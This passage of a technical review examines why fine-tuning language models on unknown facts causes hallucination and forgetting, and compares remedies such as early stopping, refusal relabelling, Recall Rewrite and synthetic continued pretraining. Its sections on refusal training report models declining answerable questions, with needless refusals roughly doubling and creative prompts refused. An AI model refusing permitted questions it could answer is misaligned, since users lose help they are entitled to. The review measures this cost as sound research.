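Readers raised two objections under Goldberg's essay. The first was that Schulman's picture holds only if fine-tuning leaves the graph unchanged. If training updates all the parameters, it can add "Solo" to the graph, much as pre-training would. This is right in the long run, but models learn unknown facts slowly, so early in training they are still being trained to give answers that aren't in the graph. The second was that OpenAI's InstructGPT paper had found fewer made-up statements after SFT than before it. That comparison doesn't vary how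 many of the training facts were unknown, so it barely tests Schulman's argument.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace the habit to a different source. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right then earns 0.1 points on average, and admitting ignorance earns zero, so a model tuned to score well should always guess. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined give no credit for "I don't know". They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some threshold $t$, and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only when the chance $p$ of being right satisfies

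$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > t.$$

Kang and colleagues had already tested this kind of incentive with reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training rewards or penalises them. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When "I don't know" also lost 3 points, the model guessed more often as the questions became less familiar. It declined more often when "I don't know" scored 0, since answering then had a positive expected score only if the chance of being right was above 60%. So a model can learn or avoid the habit of guessing depending on what training rewards, and unknown facts in the SFT data are only one possible source of that habit.

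Kalai and colleagues also show that some guessing starts before fine-tuning. If a fifth of the birthdays in the pre-training text appear only once, a well-calibrated base model should get at least about a fifth of birthday questions wrong.

The argument so far concerns questions the model can't answer. The habit doesn't easily explain why the model also gets known facts wrong, because the timing doesn't fit. By Goldberg's reasoning, the harm should come from examples the model generalises from, and memorising should be harmless. But in the experiments of Gekhman and colleagues and of Kaplan and colleagues, accuracy on known facts fell as the model memorised the unknown ones.

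Training a model to give answers it has no knowledge to support was not enough to cause the loss either. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention parameters, the model trained on the same unknown facts but memorised almost none of them. It answered 93.1% of the held-out known questions correctly, compared with 78.0% after ordinary training.

### Is the model full?

In a later paper of their *Physics of Language Models* series (2024), Allen-Zhu and Li measured how much factual knowledge a model can hold. They trained small models from scratch on invented facts and calculated the minimum number of bits needed to record what each model had learned. The models stored roughly 2 bits per parameter after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, and about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter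 for GPT-type models.

At 2 bits per parameter, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that Kaplan and colleagues used could hold 3 billion bits. Storing the country of each of their million invented places would take 7.6 bits per place, or 0.25% of that capacity in total. If the model also had to record which million of all possible eight-character codes are names, it would need about 13 more bits per fact, for a total of roughly 0.7%.

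At 20 bits each, the 8,000 unknown facts in their main experiment take up only 0.005% of the model's capacity, yet accuracy on known facts fell by 15 points. Even if pre-training had filled the model and each new bit replaced an old one, the loss should have been too small to notice. Models with about five times as many parameters still lost 11–12 points.

These figures are rough because they come from models trained only on invented biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li found that capacity for useful facts fell by a factor of 20 at 100 exposures when the training text had seven junk tokens for every useful one. Even if capacity were 20 times smaller than estimated here, the 8,000 facts would take up 0.1% of it.

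### Invented places with familiar and unfamiliar names

Kaplan and colleagues designed their experiment with invented places so that the three explanations predict different results. They kept the question the same, "Which country is X located in?", and changed only the kind of name used for X.

One set consisted of made-up place names that resembled real ones, such as "Bergadena", and the other of random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The researchers made the first set by recombining tokens from real names, keeping first, middle and last tokens in their original positions. They discarded any result that matched a real place.

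The model learned all the new facts, whether there were 1,000 or a million. With name-like places, its accuracy on held-out known facts fell from its peak by a few points for the smallest sets, and the drop grew to 39 points at a million facts. With identifiers, the drop stayed between 0 and 4 points at every size.

A shortage of space is unlikely to explain this result, since a million identifiers need at least as much space as a million name-like places. The result is also evidence against a general habit of answering as the cause, because both models had equal practice giving answers they had no basis for.

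The answers made little difference. In further runs with a million facts, the researchers replaced the real countries with invented country names or random labels. Training on name-like places lowered scores by 38 to 41 points whatever the answers were, and training on identifiers always lowered them by 4.

One weakness of this comparison is that all the identifiers start with "Loc_", so the model could learn to treat questions about them as a separate kind. Whatever it learned from them, including a habit of guessing, might then not carry over to real cities such as Milan. The researchers partly addressed this with a graded version, in which they replaced one or two tokens in each name-like place name with tokens of the kind found in identifiers. Before any fine-tuning, they measured the cosine similarity between the base model's hidden states for these names and its hidden states for real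 cities. Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. They then fine-tuned a model on 10,000 facts of each kind.

| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Drop on known facts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| Name-like, two tokens replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| Name-like, one token replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| Name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

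The damage rises with the similarity that existed before training. The four conditions can't show that similarity is the cause, because a habit tied to ordinary-looking names would also carry over less as the names became stranger. But the result does rule out the simplest habit explanation, in which only the number of unsupported answers matters.

Most unknown facts in real training sets are about people and places with ordinary names, which resemble Bergadena much more than Loc_fcfb46ee. Benedict is an extreme case, because the name also belongs to popes, saints and another town.

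### Drift in the hidden states

If learning about Bergadena disturbs what the model has stored about Milan, the disturbance might be visible inside the model. Kaplan and colleagues recorded the hidden state at the last token of each held-out subject, in the middle layer of the network, and tracked how far it moved during training. With $H_0(x)$ for the hidden state before fine-tuning and $H_t(x)$ for the state after $t$ steps, the drift is the average of

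$$1 - \cos\bigl(H_0(x), H_t(x)\bigr).$$

In the first epoch, drift rose to about 5% with both kinds of names, presumably because the model was learning the question format. It then stayed at that level with identifiers but rose to about 11% with name-like places as the model learned the new facts. Self-distillation, which penalises departures from the output probabilities of an earlier copy of the model, kept drift near 5% even with name-like places and prevented most of the forgetting.

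The known subjects shifted relative to one another. Their similarities to each other changed by 0.07 on average, compared with 0.02 under self-distillation. Their average similarity to the invented places fell by about 0.09, which suggests that the model made room for the new names by moving nearby known subjects away.

These measurements show that drift and forgetting occur together, but not that the drift causes the forgetting, because self-distillation could reduce both for some other reason.

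### Why overlap should matter

Kaplan and colleagues explain the pattern by treating the model as an associative memory, a store that returns an answer when given a key. Each subject $x$ has a key $k_x$, the vector that represents it inside the model. Each possible answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$. The memory is a matrix that adds up one product for every stored fact:

$$W = \sum_x u_{f(x)}\, k_x^\top,$$

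where $f(x)$ is the stored answer for $x$. To answer a question about Milan, the model multiplies $W$ by Milan's key and compares the result with each answer's direction. The score of answer $y$ is

$$s_y(\text{Milan}) = u_y^\top W k_{\text{Milan}} = \sum_x (u_y \cdot u_{f(x)})(k_x \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}).$$

Suppose every key has length one. If the keys were all at right angles, $k_x \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}$ would be zero for every subject except Milan, leaving only the term that points to Italy. Real keys overlap, so every similar subject adds a little of its own answer. The answer for Milan is still Italy as long as Italy's score is the highest.

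Now train the model on the fact that Bergadena is in Greece. The SFT loss pushes up the score of the training answer and pushes down the others in proportion to their current probabilities $p_y$. One small training step with learning rate $\eta$ therefore changes the memory by

$$\Delta W = \eta\,(u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\,k_{\text{Bergadena}}^\top, \qquad \bar u = \sum_y p_y u_y.$$

This has the same form as the products already in the memory. To find its effect on Milan, multiply the change by Milan's key:

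$$\Delta s_y(\text{Milan}) = \eta\,\bigl[u_y \cdot (u_{\text{Greece}} - \bar u)\bigr]\,(k_{\text{Bergadena}} \cdot k_{\text{Milan}}).$$

The part in square brackets is the same for every old fact. Only the last factor, the overlap between the two keys, depends on Milan. Suppose the step raises the score of Greece by 1 for Bergadena. It then raises the score of Greece for Milan by 0.7 if the overlap is 0.7, but by only 0.05 if the overlap is 0.05. The model forgets Milan's country once enough of these steps have raised some other country's score above Italy's.

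Thousands of new facts push Milan towards many different countries, and these pushes partly cancel. What remains behaves roughly like a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of

$$S = \sum_j (k_j \cdot k_{\text{Milan}})^2,$$

where the sum runs over the new subjects. If $m$ is Italy's lead over the next country and $d$ is the number of dimensions in a key, the chance of forgetting is approximately

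$$g\!\left(\frac{m}{\eta\sqrt{S/d}}\right),$$

where $g$ is a decreasing function. More new facts and more overlap both make $S$ larger, and so make forgetting more likely.

The formula also fits two earlier findings. Facts the model knew less firmly have a smaller lead $m$, and Kaplan and colleagues found larger losses on MaybeKnown facts than on HighlyKnown ones. Once the model is certain that Bergadena is in Greece, $\bar u$ equals $u_{\text{Greece}}$ and the step shrinks to zero, which would explain why the damage levelled off after the model had learned the new facts.

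### Where the derivation falls short

The derivation holds the keys fixed, but the drift measurements show that the hidden states move in the real model. It also assumes that the new facts all have different answers and that none shares the old fact's answer, but in the experiment a million places had only a couple of hundred countries as answers. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledge both simplifications and use the formula only to predict which conditions cause more forgetting.

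Even as a ranking of damage, $S$ is hard to reconcile with the paper's own results. If the measured similarities are used as the overlaps, a million identifiers with an average similarity of 0.45 to real cities give an $S$ of at least $1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.45^2$, or about 200,000. Ten thousand name-like places can't give more than 10,000, because no similarity exceeds 1. The identifiers should therefore have done more damage, but the drop was at most 4 points for the identifiers and 10.3 for the name-like places.

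A likely reason is that much of the 0.45 reflects features that all these strings share, which don't help the model tell one place from another. If so, the overlap that matters for identifiers is much smaller than the measured similarity. Raw similarity ranks the four kinds of names correctly when the number of facts is fixed, but it can't predict how many identifiers would do as much harm as a given number of name-like places.

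### Less attention to the name

A model can also get a known fact wrong because it fails to retrieve it, even though the fact is still stored. Ghosal, Hashimoto and Raghunathan (2024), in *Understanding Finetuning for Factual Knowledge Extraction*, proposed that fine-tuning on poorly stored facts encourages a shortcut. When asked for someone's occupation, a model can use what it knows about that person, or ignore the name and give a common occupation such as "actor". If the model has stored little about the person, the shortcut is the easier way to reduce the loss.

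This can provably happen in a model with a single attention layer. Fine-tuning on weakly stored facts can shift attention from the name to the words that indicate the type of question, while fine-tuning on strongly stored facts counteracts the shift. The model may then answer wrongly even though the matrix that stores the facts hasn't changed. It stops recalling weakly stored facts first, because they need more attention on the name to outweigh the generic answer.

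Their experiments with Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B agreed with the theory. Models fine-tuned on the better-known half of a dataset were more accurate than those fine-tuned on the other half, by 7% on MMLU, 6% on the PopQA question set and 4% on EntityQuestions.

*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, from late 2025, looked for the shift in attention directly. The researchers invented 3,000 people, each with a birth year, death year, university and field of study. They used continued pre-training to teach Qwen2.5-1.5B the details of 2,000 of them, so they controlled which facts were known. They then fine-tuned the model for three epochs and measured how much attention it gave to the person's name just before it answered.

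Replacing all the known facts of one type in the training data with unknown ones cut accuracy on known facts of that type by more than half. As the share of unknown facts in a type rose, both accuracy and the model's attention to the name fell. Finishing the training with a small batch of known facts raised both again. This worked even for types of fact that the batch didn't include, so the model must still have stored many of the answers it had been getting wrong.

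To test whether attention was the cause, the researchers added a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to what it had been before training. This greatly reduced errors on facts of the affected type and on real questions from Wikidata. But on the Wikidata questions, attention to the name fell further with the penalty than without it, even though accuracy improved. The amount of attention to the name therefore can't be the whole explanation, and something else in the output of those layers seems to matter too.

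In the same study, damage spread to other tasks mainly through shared wording. The researchers trained the model on a reasoning task with unknown facts and tested it on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 25.6 points on the original task, by 16.6 points on variants with similar wording but a different meaning, and by only 6.7 points on variants with the same meaning in different words.

This seems to conflict with the experiment on invented places, where the questions about identifiers had the same wording as the questions about real cities, apart from the name, and did almost no harm. The amount of training may explain the difference. Kaplan and colleagues trained until the model had learned every new fact, which it can't do without using the name. In the 2025 study, three epochs were probably too few to learn most of the unknown facts, since the researchers ran a separate 20-epoch version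 for that purpose. A shortcut would help a model more at that stage. No experiment has measured both attention to the name and overlap between names in the same training run.

### Different causes for different errors

Interference is the best-supported explanation for why a model gets known facts wrong after long training. It explains both the timing and the effect of the names, while a shortage of space explains neither. Weaker attention to the name may cause more of the damage in short runs, and it fits Gong and colleagues' finding that a better prompt can recover many of the missing answers. It also overlaps with the habit explanation, since a model that ignores the name and gives a typical answer is guessing.

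Kaplan and colleagues measured accuracy on questions the base model had answered reliably, for which a refusal would have been a mistake. They did not test whether a model becomes less willing to say "I don't know", so their results can't rule out the habit explanation for questions the model could never answer. The evidence on those questions comes from Kang and colleagues, whose models handled unfamiliar questions the way such questions had been handled in training, and from Becker and colleagues, who observed a fall in refusals.

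A model can make one or both kinds of error. For example, a model trained on a million random identifiers might still place Milan in Italy but name a country for any invented town a user asks about.

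## What should be done with training examples the model cannot answer?

Developers often use SFT to teach a model how to behave, and the facts in the training answers are incidental. A developer may include "Where is Benedict located?" only to teach the model to reply with a short place name, so it doesn't matter if the model never learns where Benedict is. The developer can therefore stop training before the model learns such facts, remove or rewrite the examples, or limit what training changes.

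### Stopping early or removing the examples

Early stopping is the easiest remedy because the developer doesn't have to identify the Unknown examples. It made them almost harmless in the mixtures that Gekhman and colleagues tested.

Removing the Unknown examples mainly helps when training has to run longer, for instance because another task in the same training set takes more epochs to learn. After Gekhman and colleagues removed them, accuracy hardly fell between the early-stopping point and epoch 50. But sorting the examples takes a lot of compute, because SliCK needs 170 answers per question, or over a million for a training set of 6,142 questions.

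### Which known facts to keep

A developer who removes unknown facts might go further and keep only the facts the model knows best. Gekhman and colleagues found that this is not the best choice. They trained models on equally many examples from different categories, and with early stopping the models answered these percentages of the test questions correctly:

| Training facts | HighlyKnown questions | MaybeKnown questions | WeaklyKnown questions | Unknown questions | All questions |
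|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown only | 98.7 | 60.1 | 9.0 | 0.6 | 40.5 |
| MaybeKnown only | 98.4 | 69.9 | 12.1 | 1.0 | 43.6 |
| Natural mixture of all four | 98.0 | 67.6 | 14.1 | 1.8 | 43.5 |

Most of the 3.1-point advantage of training on MaybeKnown rather than HighlyKnown examples comes from the MaybeKnown test questions, which make up about a quarter of the test set. A 9.8-point gain on them adds 2.5 points overall. HighlyKnown examples probably help less because the base model already ranks the right answer first for those facts, so they do little to train it to favour a right answer over close competitors.

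With early stopping, the model trained on the natural mixture did just as well as the MaybeKnown model, even though about a third of the mixture was Unknown. A developer who can stop early therefore gains almost nothing by sorting the facts. After 50 epochs, the mixture model's score had fallen to 41.8%, while the MaybeKnown model still scored 43.2%.

Training only on MaybeKnown facts can still weaken a model's knowledge of facts it knew well. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen2-7B and LLaMA3-8B this way, then sorted the facts again by how well each model knew them. Of the facts that had been HighlyKnown, 9% in Qwen2 and 1% in LLaMA3 had dropped to WeaklyKnown or Unknown. This wasn't sampling noise, because no fact fell that far when they sorted the facts twice without training in between.

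The second stage trained the models again on the facts that were now MaybeKnown, with a fifth of the HighlyKnown facts mixed in to limit forgetting. Accuracy rose from 33.0% to 33.8% in Qwen2 and from 39.2% to 39.6% in LLaMA3. Further rounds on Qwen2 brought no gain, so the second stage is hard to justify if sorting the facts takes a lot of compute.

### Changing the answer to "I don't know"

A model trained only on facts it knows may never see an example of declining to answer. Developers can create such examples from the questions the model cannot answer. *R-Tuning* (2023) made this approach well known. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes it as finding the questions the model gets wrong, then fine-tuning the model to respond to them with a refusal such as "I don't know."

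The original experiments used LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters and a similar 3-billion-parameter model. After one epoch, the models were much more accurate on the questions they answered than ordinary fine-tuned models were on all questions. The pre-trained models also did well on these answered questions, so the fine-tuned models mostly answered when they had the knowledge to do so.

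Gekhman and colleagues tested relabelling on a training set that was half Known and half Unknown. They report the share of questions answered and the accuracy on those questions, which gives the following results per 100 test questions:

| Training answers for Unknown facts | Stopping point | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The true answer | Early stopping | 43.0 | 57.0 | 0 |
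| "I don't know" | Early stopping | 36.3 | 22.4 | 41.3 |
| The true answer | 50 epochs | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 50 epochs | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

With early stopping, relabelling avoided about 35 wrong answers per 100 questions but lost about 7 right ones. Accuracy on the questions the model answered was 61.8% whether training stopped early or ran longer, so relabelling also removed most of the harm from long training.

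Some of the refusals were needless. Only 33 of every 100 test questions were Unknown to the base model, so at least 8 of the 41 refusals, or about one in five, were on questions it sometimes answered correctly. The share is higher if the model also answered some Unknown questions.

The number of needless refusals probably depends on how the developer labels the training questions. If the developer judges each question by a single answer from the model, a question that the model gets right half the time has a 50% chance of being paired with "I don't know". Training would then teach the model to decline MaybeKnown questions, which it could have learned to answer more reliably.

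### Removing unknown claims from long answers

A long answer usually mixes known and unknown claims, so deleting the whole example or replacing it with a refusal discards useful material. Becker and colleagues' method, Recall Rewrite, removes only the unknown claims. They applied it to 3,467 prompts and answers from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations written by volunteers. The base model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and GPT-5 mini did everything except answer the test questions.

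1. GPT-5 mini splits each training answer into separate claims, 18.5 on average. It sets aside the 38% that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions or inferences from the prompt, and these stay in the answer.
2. For each remaining claim, it writes five differently worded questions that someone could answer without seeing the original prompt.
3. The base model answers each question twice at a temperature of 0.5, which gives ten answers per claim.
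4. GPT-5 mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or is unrelated.
5. A decision rule labels the claim as known or unknown.
6. GPT-5 mini rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims. If too little remains, it replaces the whole answer with a refusal.

For question $j$, let $e_j$ be the number of answers that support the claim and $d_j$ the number that contradict it. The claim counts as known if

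$$\#\{j : e_j \ge 1\} \ge 2 \quad\text{and}\quad \#\{j : d_j \ge 1\} \le 2.$$

At least two of the five questions must produce a supporting answer, and at most two may produce a contradicting one. The first condition guards against a question that reveals the answer. The second allows for vague questions that have more than one correct answer.

One training answer included the claim that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. The base model gave 27% in all ten of its answers, which is dark matter's share of matter and energy combined. Recall Rewrite removed the 85% figure, though it was correct, because the base model could not recall it, and left the rest of the explanation in place.

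The rule can also remove facts that the base model knows. For example, it removed the claim that Warsaw became the capital of the Polish–Lithuanian Commonwealth in 1596. Seven of the ten answers supported the claim and nine gave the right year, but three answers, each to a different question, named the wrong city. That was one more contradiction than the rule allows.

The rule is strict when wrong answers contradict the claim, because a question then avoids contradiction only if both its answers are right, and at least three of the five questions must do so. If each answer is right half the time, independently of the others, a claim has only about a 10% chance of passing. That chance rises to 75% if each answer is right 80% of the time, and to 95% if each is right 90% of the time. Recall Rewrite may therefore discard many of the half-known facts that were the most useful training examples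 in the short-answer experiments. No experiment has tested whether they are equally useful in long answers.

Of the claims that needed stored knowledge, 79% passed. The rewriting removed no claims from 1,127 answers and turned 302 into refusals.

### Four ways to match answers to the model's knowledge

Becker and colleagues compared Recall Rewrite with ordinary SFT and three other methods:

- **FLAME**, from 2024, replaces the training answer with one that the base model generates. It keeps the original answer for prompts that need no factual knowledge, such as requests for a summary.
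- **UNIT**, from 2025, splits the original answer into claims and removes those to which the base model assigns a low probability.
- **Evidence Rewrite**, their own variant of FLAME, checks the claims in the base model's answer against Wikipedia and keeps only the supported ones.

They trained a model on each version of the data and asked each model to write biographies of 500 people. The numbers of false claims below are calculated from the numbers and percentages of true claims they reported.

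| Method | Refusals | True claims | False claims | Share true | FActScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard SFT | 4 | 5,061 | about 9,000 | 36.0% | 34.1 |
| FLAME | 6 | 5,066 | about 9,800 | 34.0% | 33.4 |
| UNIT | 3 | 5,043 | about 6,100 | 45.1% | 43.1 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 6 | 3,663 | about 5,000 | 42.3% | 39.9 |
| Recall Rewrite | 252 | 2,561 | about 2,000 | 56.2% | 76.4 |

FLAME probably fails because a base model also generates false claims, and FLAME then trains the model on them. Evidence Rewrite removes those errors, but it can't recover facts that the base model had learned but left out of its output. UNIT avoided about a third of the false claims while losing almost no true ones.

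Recall Rewrite's lead over standard SFT in FActScore comes mostly from refusals. FActScore is the average share of true claims per biography, and a refusal counts as 100% true. The 252 refusals contribute 50.4 of Recall Rewrite's 76.4 points. If refusals scored zero, Recall Rewrite would get 26.0 and standard SFT 33.3.

The method still makes what the model writes more accurate. On the 248 people for whom both models wrote a biography, standard SFT averaged 14.7 true and 15.6 false claims (about 49% true), while Recall Rewrite averaged 10.3 true and 8.0 false (about 56% true).

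Much of the method's effect comes from the refusals in the training data. When Becker and colleagues kept only 100 of the 302 refusals, the trained model refused to write 66 biographies instead of 252. Its share of true claims fell to 43.9%, slightly below UNIT's, and it made far fewer true claims than UNIT did. Refusals also changed more than anything else in their experiment on the share of known claims. On another base model, OLMo 3 7B, Recall Rewrite raised refusals from 3 to 120 and FActScore from 35.2 to 56.6.

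### The cost of refusing too often

Most of the refused biographies would have been inaccurate. For 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the claims in the standard model's biography were true, and only one person's biography was mostly right. The results were more mixed on a broader test of 500 subjects, where Recall Rewrite refused 55 times. In eight of those cases, at least 70% of the standard model's claims were true, including all 21 of the standard model's claims about the blood thinner Lovenox.

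A third test, UnknownBench, mixes equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions. The unanswerable ones rest on a false premise or ask about something invented. Becker and colleagues report how many unanswerable questions each model refused and what share of its refusals were justified. Together these give the rate of needless refusals:

| Type of unanswerable question | Refused when unanswerable: standard SFT | Recall Rewrite | Refused when answerable: standard SFT | Recall Rewrite |
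|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premise | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concept | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Noun replaced by an invented one | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Needless refusals roughly doubled on all three parts. On the last, the model turned down nearly half of the questions it should have answered.

Errors in the rewriting step probably account for some of this. In 7 of the 302 training refusals, GPT-5 mini had removed no claims, and in 114 it had removed at most a quarter of the claims that needed stored knowledge. Many of these examples had answers containing code, and others asked for a joke or a drawing made of text characters. After training, the model refused 30 of the 541 prompts on an instruction-following test, mostly creative tasks that require little or no factual knowledge. Becker and colleagues suggest never allowing a refusal when no claim was removed, but this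 would fix only the 7 clearest cases. A developer could also allow a refusal only when most of the claims are unknown.

Rewriting the 3,467 answers with GPT-5 mini cost $44, or about $13,000 per million answers. The base model also has to generate ten answers for every claim that needs stored knowledge, about 400,000 in this experiment.

### Changing the training and keeping the answers

A developer can avoid sorting examples by training only the model's attention layers. When Kaplan and colleagues did this, the model learned almost none of the unknown facts, and its accuracy on held-out known facts stayed at 93%, compared with 78% after ordinary SFT.

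Freezing slightly weakens the behaviour that SFT is meant to teach. When Kaplan and colleagues trained a model on the Alpaca instruction data, a judge model preferred its responses on a standard test 50.5% of the time after ordinary SFT and 47.2% after attention-only training, up from 38.8% for the base model. Attention-only training achieved about 70% of the improvement, and accuracy on held-out facts was 86.0%, compared with 79.5% for ordinary SFT. Freezing probably doesn't make the model decline more questions, because the training answers stay the same.

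Another method changes only the order of the examples, putting a small batch of known facts at the end of training. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* calls this KnownPatch (some write "KnowPatch") and tests it in a deliberately bad case, where all the other training facts are unknown. When known facts made up the last 20% of the data, accuracy on held-out known facts came close to that of a model trained entirely on known facts. On real questions from Wikidata, it was slightly higher than that model's.

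The same examples in shuffled order did worse, even when only 5% of them were known, so the benefit comes partly from the order. KnownPatch also requires less sorting than removing every unknown example, because the developer can stop after finding enough known ones for the final batch. Its main results come from a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with supporting runs on models of up to 32 billion parameters. Like freezing, it gives the model no examples of when to refuse.

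### Choosing a remedy

If cost matters most, the developer should stop training early, using a development set that includes factual questions to decide when. If training has to run longer, attention-only training doesn't require sorting the examples, and KnownPatch requires sorting only a few. Attention-only training is the safer choice if the model must not learn the new facts, and KnownPatch is safer if response quality matters more.

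If coverage matters most, the developer should remove unknown claims without adding refusals. For long answers, UNIT has the best results of the methods compared here. For short answers, the developer should keep both the HighlyKnown and MaybeKnown facts.

In the short-answer experiment, relabelling with refusals lost 6.7 right answers and avoided 34.6 wrong ones per 100 questions. This is therefore worthwhile if a wrong answer does more than about a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good.

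For long answers, Recall Rewrite should be compared with UNIT, which is already better than standard SFT. On the biographies, Recall Rewrite made about 2,500 fewer true claims than UNIT and 4,100 fewer false ones, so it is the better choice if a false claim does more than 0.6 times as much harm as a true one does good. On the broader set of subjects, it made about 2,000 fewer true claims and only 700 fewer false ones, so a false claim would have to do more than about 2.7 times as much harm as a true one does good. Recall Rewrite therefore suits a model that is often asked about obscure people, or one whose errors are dangerous. For a general assistant asked mostly about familiar subjects, it would leave out too many true claims.

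## What works better when the model must acquire new facts?

Sometimes the purpose of training is to teach the model new facts, as when a company wants an assistant to know its products. Early stopping and frozen layers don't help in this case, because they work by preventing the model from learning those facts. The developer can instead teach the model the facts before SFT, change the SFT loss so that learning them does less damage, or leave the parameters unchanged and put the facts in the prompt.

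### Background documents before SFT

In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue and colleagues tested continued pre-training, which means further next-token training on running text. For each entity the base model knew too little about, they collected about 20 documents from Wikidata, Google Search and OpenAI's o1 model. They avoided text copied from the unlearned training examples, so the documents gave background rather than just repeating the answers. These documents made up 20% of the training text, and the rest was general text from OpenWebText and BookCorpus. They then repeated SFT on the original examples.

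| Dataset | Learn rate, SFT alone | Learn rate, continued pre-training and SFT | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 65.3% | 82.1% | 8.3 |
| LegalBench | 62.5% | 80.5% | 7.9 |
| TechFAQ | 68.1% | 83.6% | 8.7 |
| FinanceBench | 63.8% | 81.7% | 8.0 |

On MedQA, continued pre-training raised the learn rate by 16.8 points, far more than extra epochs of SFT had. It remains unclear exactly what the learn rate measures, but accuracy rose too. (The main text puts the MedQA gain at 12.5% and doesn't explain the difference.)

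We can't tell from the comparison why the documents helped, because they provided more exposures, more varied wording and extra information at the same time, and the model was also trained on a lot of general text. Training on the general text alone would have been a useful control.

The same paper has a much less encouraging result for OLMo 2-7B. The researchers chose documents to fill that model's gaps and resolve its conflicts with the SFT data. After continued pre-training, its scores fell on every general benchmark they report:

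| Benchmark | What it tests | Change |
|---|---|---|
| BBH | Reasoning | −1.2% |
| AGIEval | Exam questions for people | −2.9% |
| MMLU | Many academic subjects | −3.5% |
| Natural Questions | Questions from Google searches | −4.3% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | −6.8% |
| MMLU-Multi | MMLU in several languages | −8.1% |

The paper classifies GPQA and Natural Questions as professional knowledge, the category where the search of the training text had found the most gaps, so these scores should have been among the most likely to rise. Yet the main text describes the OLMo 2 results as showing "similar trends" to the others.

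Xue and colleagues suggest that the scores fell because absorbing new and contradictory information temporarily disrupts the knowledge a model already has. The largest falls came where the SFT data had the most missing and conflicting knowledge, which fits this hypothesis, but the researchers did not test it. If the disruption is temporary, the scores should recover with more training. If the new facts cause it, equally long training on general text alone should not lower the scores.

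The general text could have caused the losses. OpenWebText and BookCorpus are in English and much narrower than OLMo 2's original training text, which would explain why the multilingual score fell most. The evidence that OLMo 2 learned what it was meant to learn consists of individual examples, such as naming a more recent US president. For the Qwen and Llama 2 models, the paper reports gains on the target tasks but no results on a comparable set of general benchmarks, so those models may have had similar losses.

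### Writing many documents from a few

Twenty documents per entity is modest. Other researchers use a language model to expand a small collection into hundreds of times as much text. *Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band et al., 2024) introduced EntiGraph, an early method of this kind. GPT-4 lists the people, places and concepts in a document, then writes a new text about how two or three of them are related, and repeats this for many combinations.

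Yang and colleagues used a method called EntiGraph to generate 455 million tokens of synthetic text from 265 articles and short books totaling 1.3 million tokens. They trained Llama 3 8B on two passes through the synthetic text, mixed with general text, and asked it 4,609 four-option questions about the originals. Its accuracy without access to the documents rose from 39.5% to 56.2%. Training on the originals alone left the model slightly worse than before. Training on repeated rephrasings of the originals worked less well than EntiGraph, and the benefit of adding more rephrased text soon shrank.

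EntiGraph is designed not to add outside information. Yang and colleagues argue that it helps by spelling out connections that the source leaves implicit. Suppose one page of a document places Benedict in Hubbard County and another places the county in Minnesota. A synthetic text about Benedict and Minnesota would state directly that the town is in that state.

They turned this idea into a simple mathematical model, in which a language model learns only the relations it has read. If each new text has a chance $a$ of stating a particular relation, the language model has read it with probability $1-(1-a)^t$ after $t$ texts. Some relations are easier to reach than others, so the formula averages over them:

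$$\text{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Bigl(1 - \sum_k \mu(k)(1-a_k)^t\Bigr).$$

Here $p$ is the share of relations that the source states, $C$ sets how much the new texts can add, and $\mu(k)$ is the share of relations with chance $a_k$. Easy connections fill in first, so each further text adds less. The formula fits the measured accuracy well, but it is flexible enough to fit many smooth curves.

If this account is right, EntiGraph avoids the Knowing–Using Gap without closing it. The model can answer a question that joins two facts because the synthetic text stated the conclusion, and it may still fail on conclusions that the text doesn't state.

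### More text or more variety?

The clearest evidence that varied text helps comes from *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), which compared several methods while holding the amount of text fixed. In Active Reading, the method the paper introduces, a model proposes ways to study a document, such as putting its events on a timeline or drawing analogies, and then writes a text for each one. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words from each method and asked it obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia.

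| Training text | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None (base model) | 7.4% |
| Source articles, repeated | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Synthetic questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active Reading | 66.3% |

Neither the amount of text nor missing answers can explain these differences. Lin and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that every method soon covered most of the answers, with synthetic questions covering slightly more than Active Reading. But the Active Reading texts about a given article shared fewer phrases with one another. Variety is therefore the most likely cause, though the methods also differ in other ways, such as how much explanation they include.

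The 66.3% version was written with the type of test in mind. A version written without that information scored 63.3%, so this advantage was small. More importantly, the base model had very probably been trained on these Wikipedia articles already. Some of the gain may be better recall of facts it had already encoded, and a company's unpublished facts could be harder to teach.

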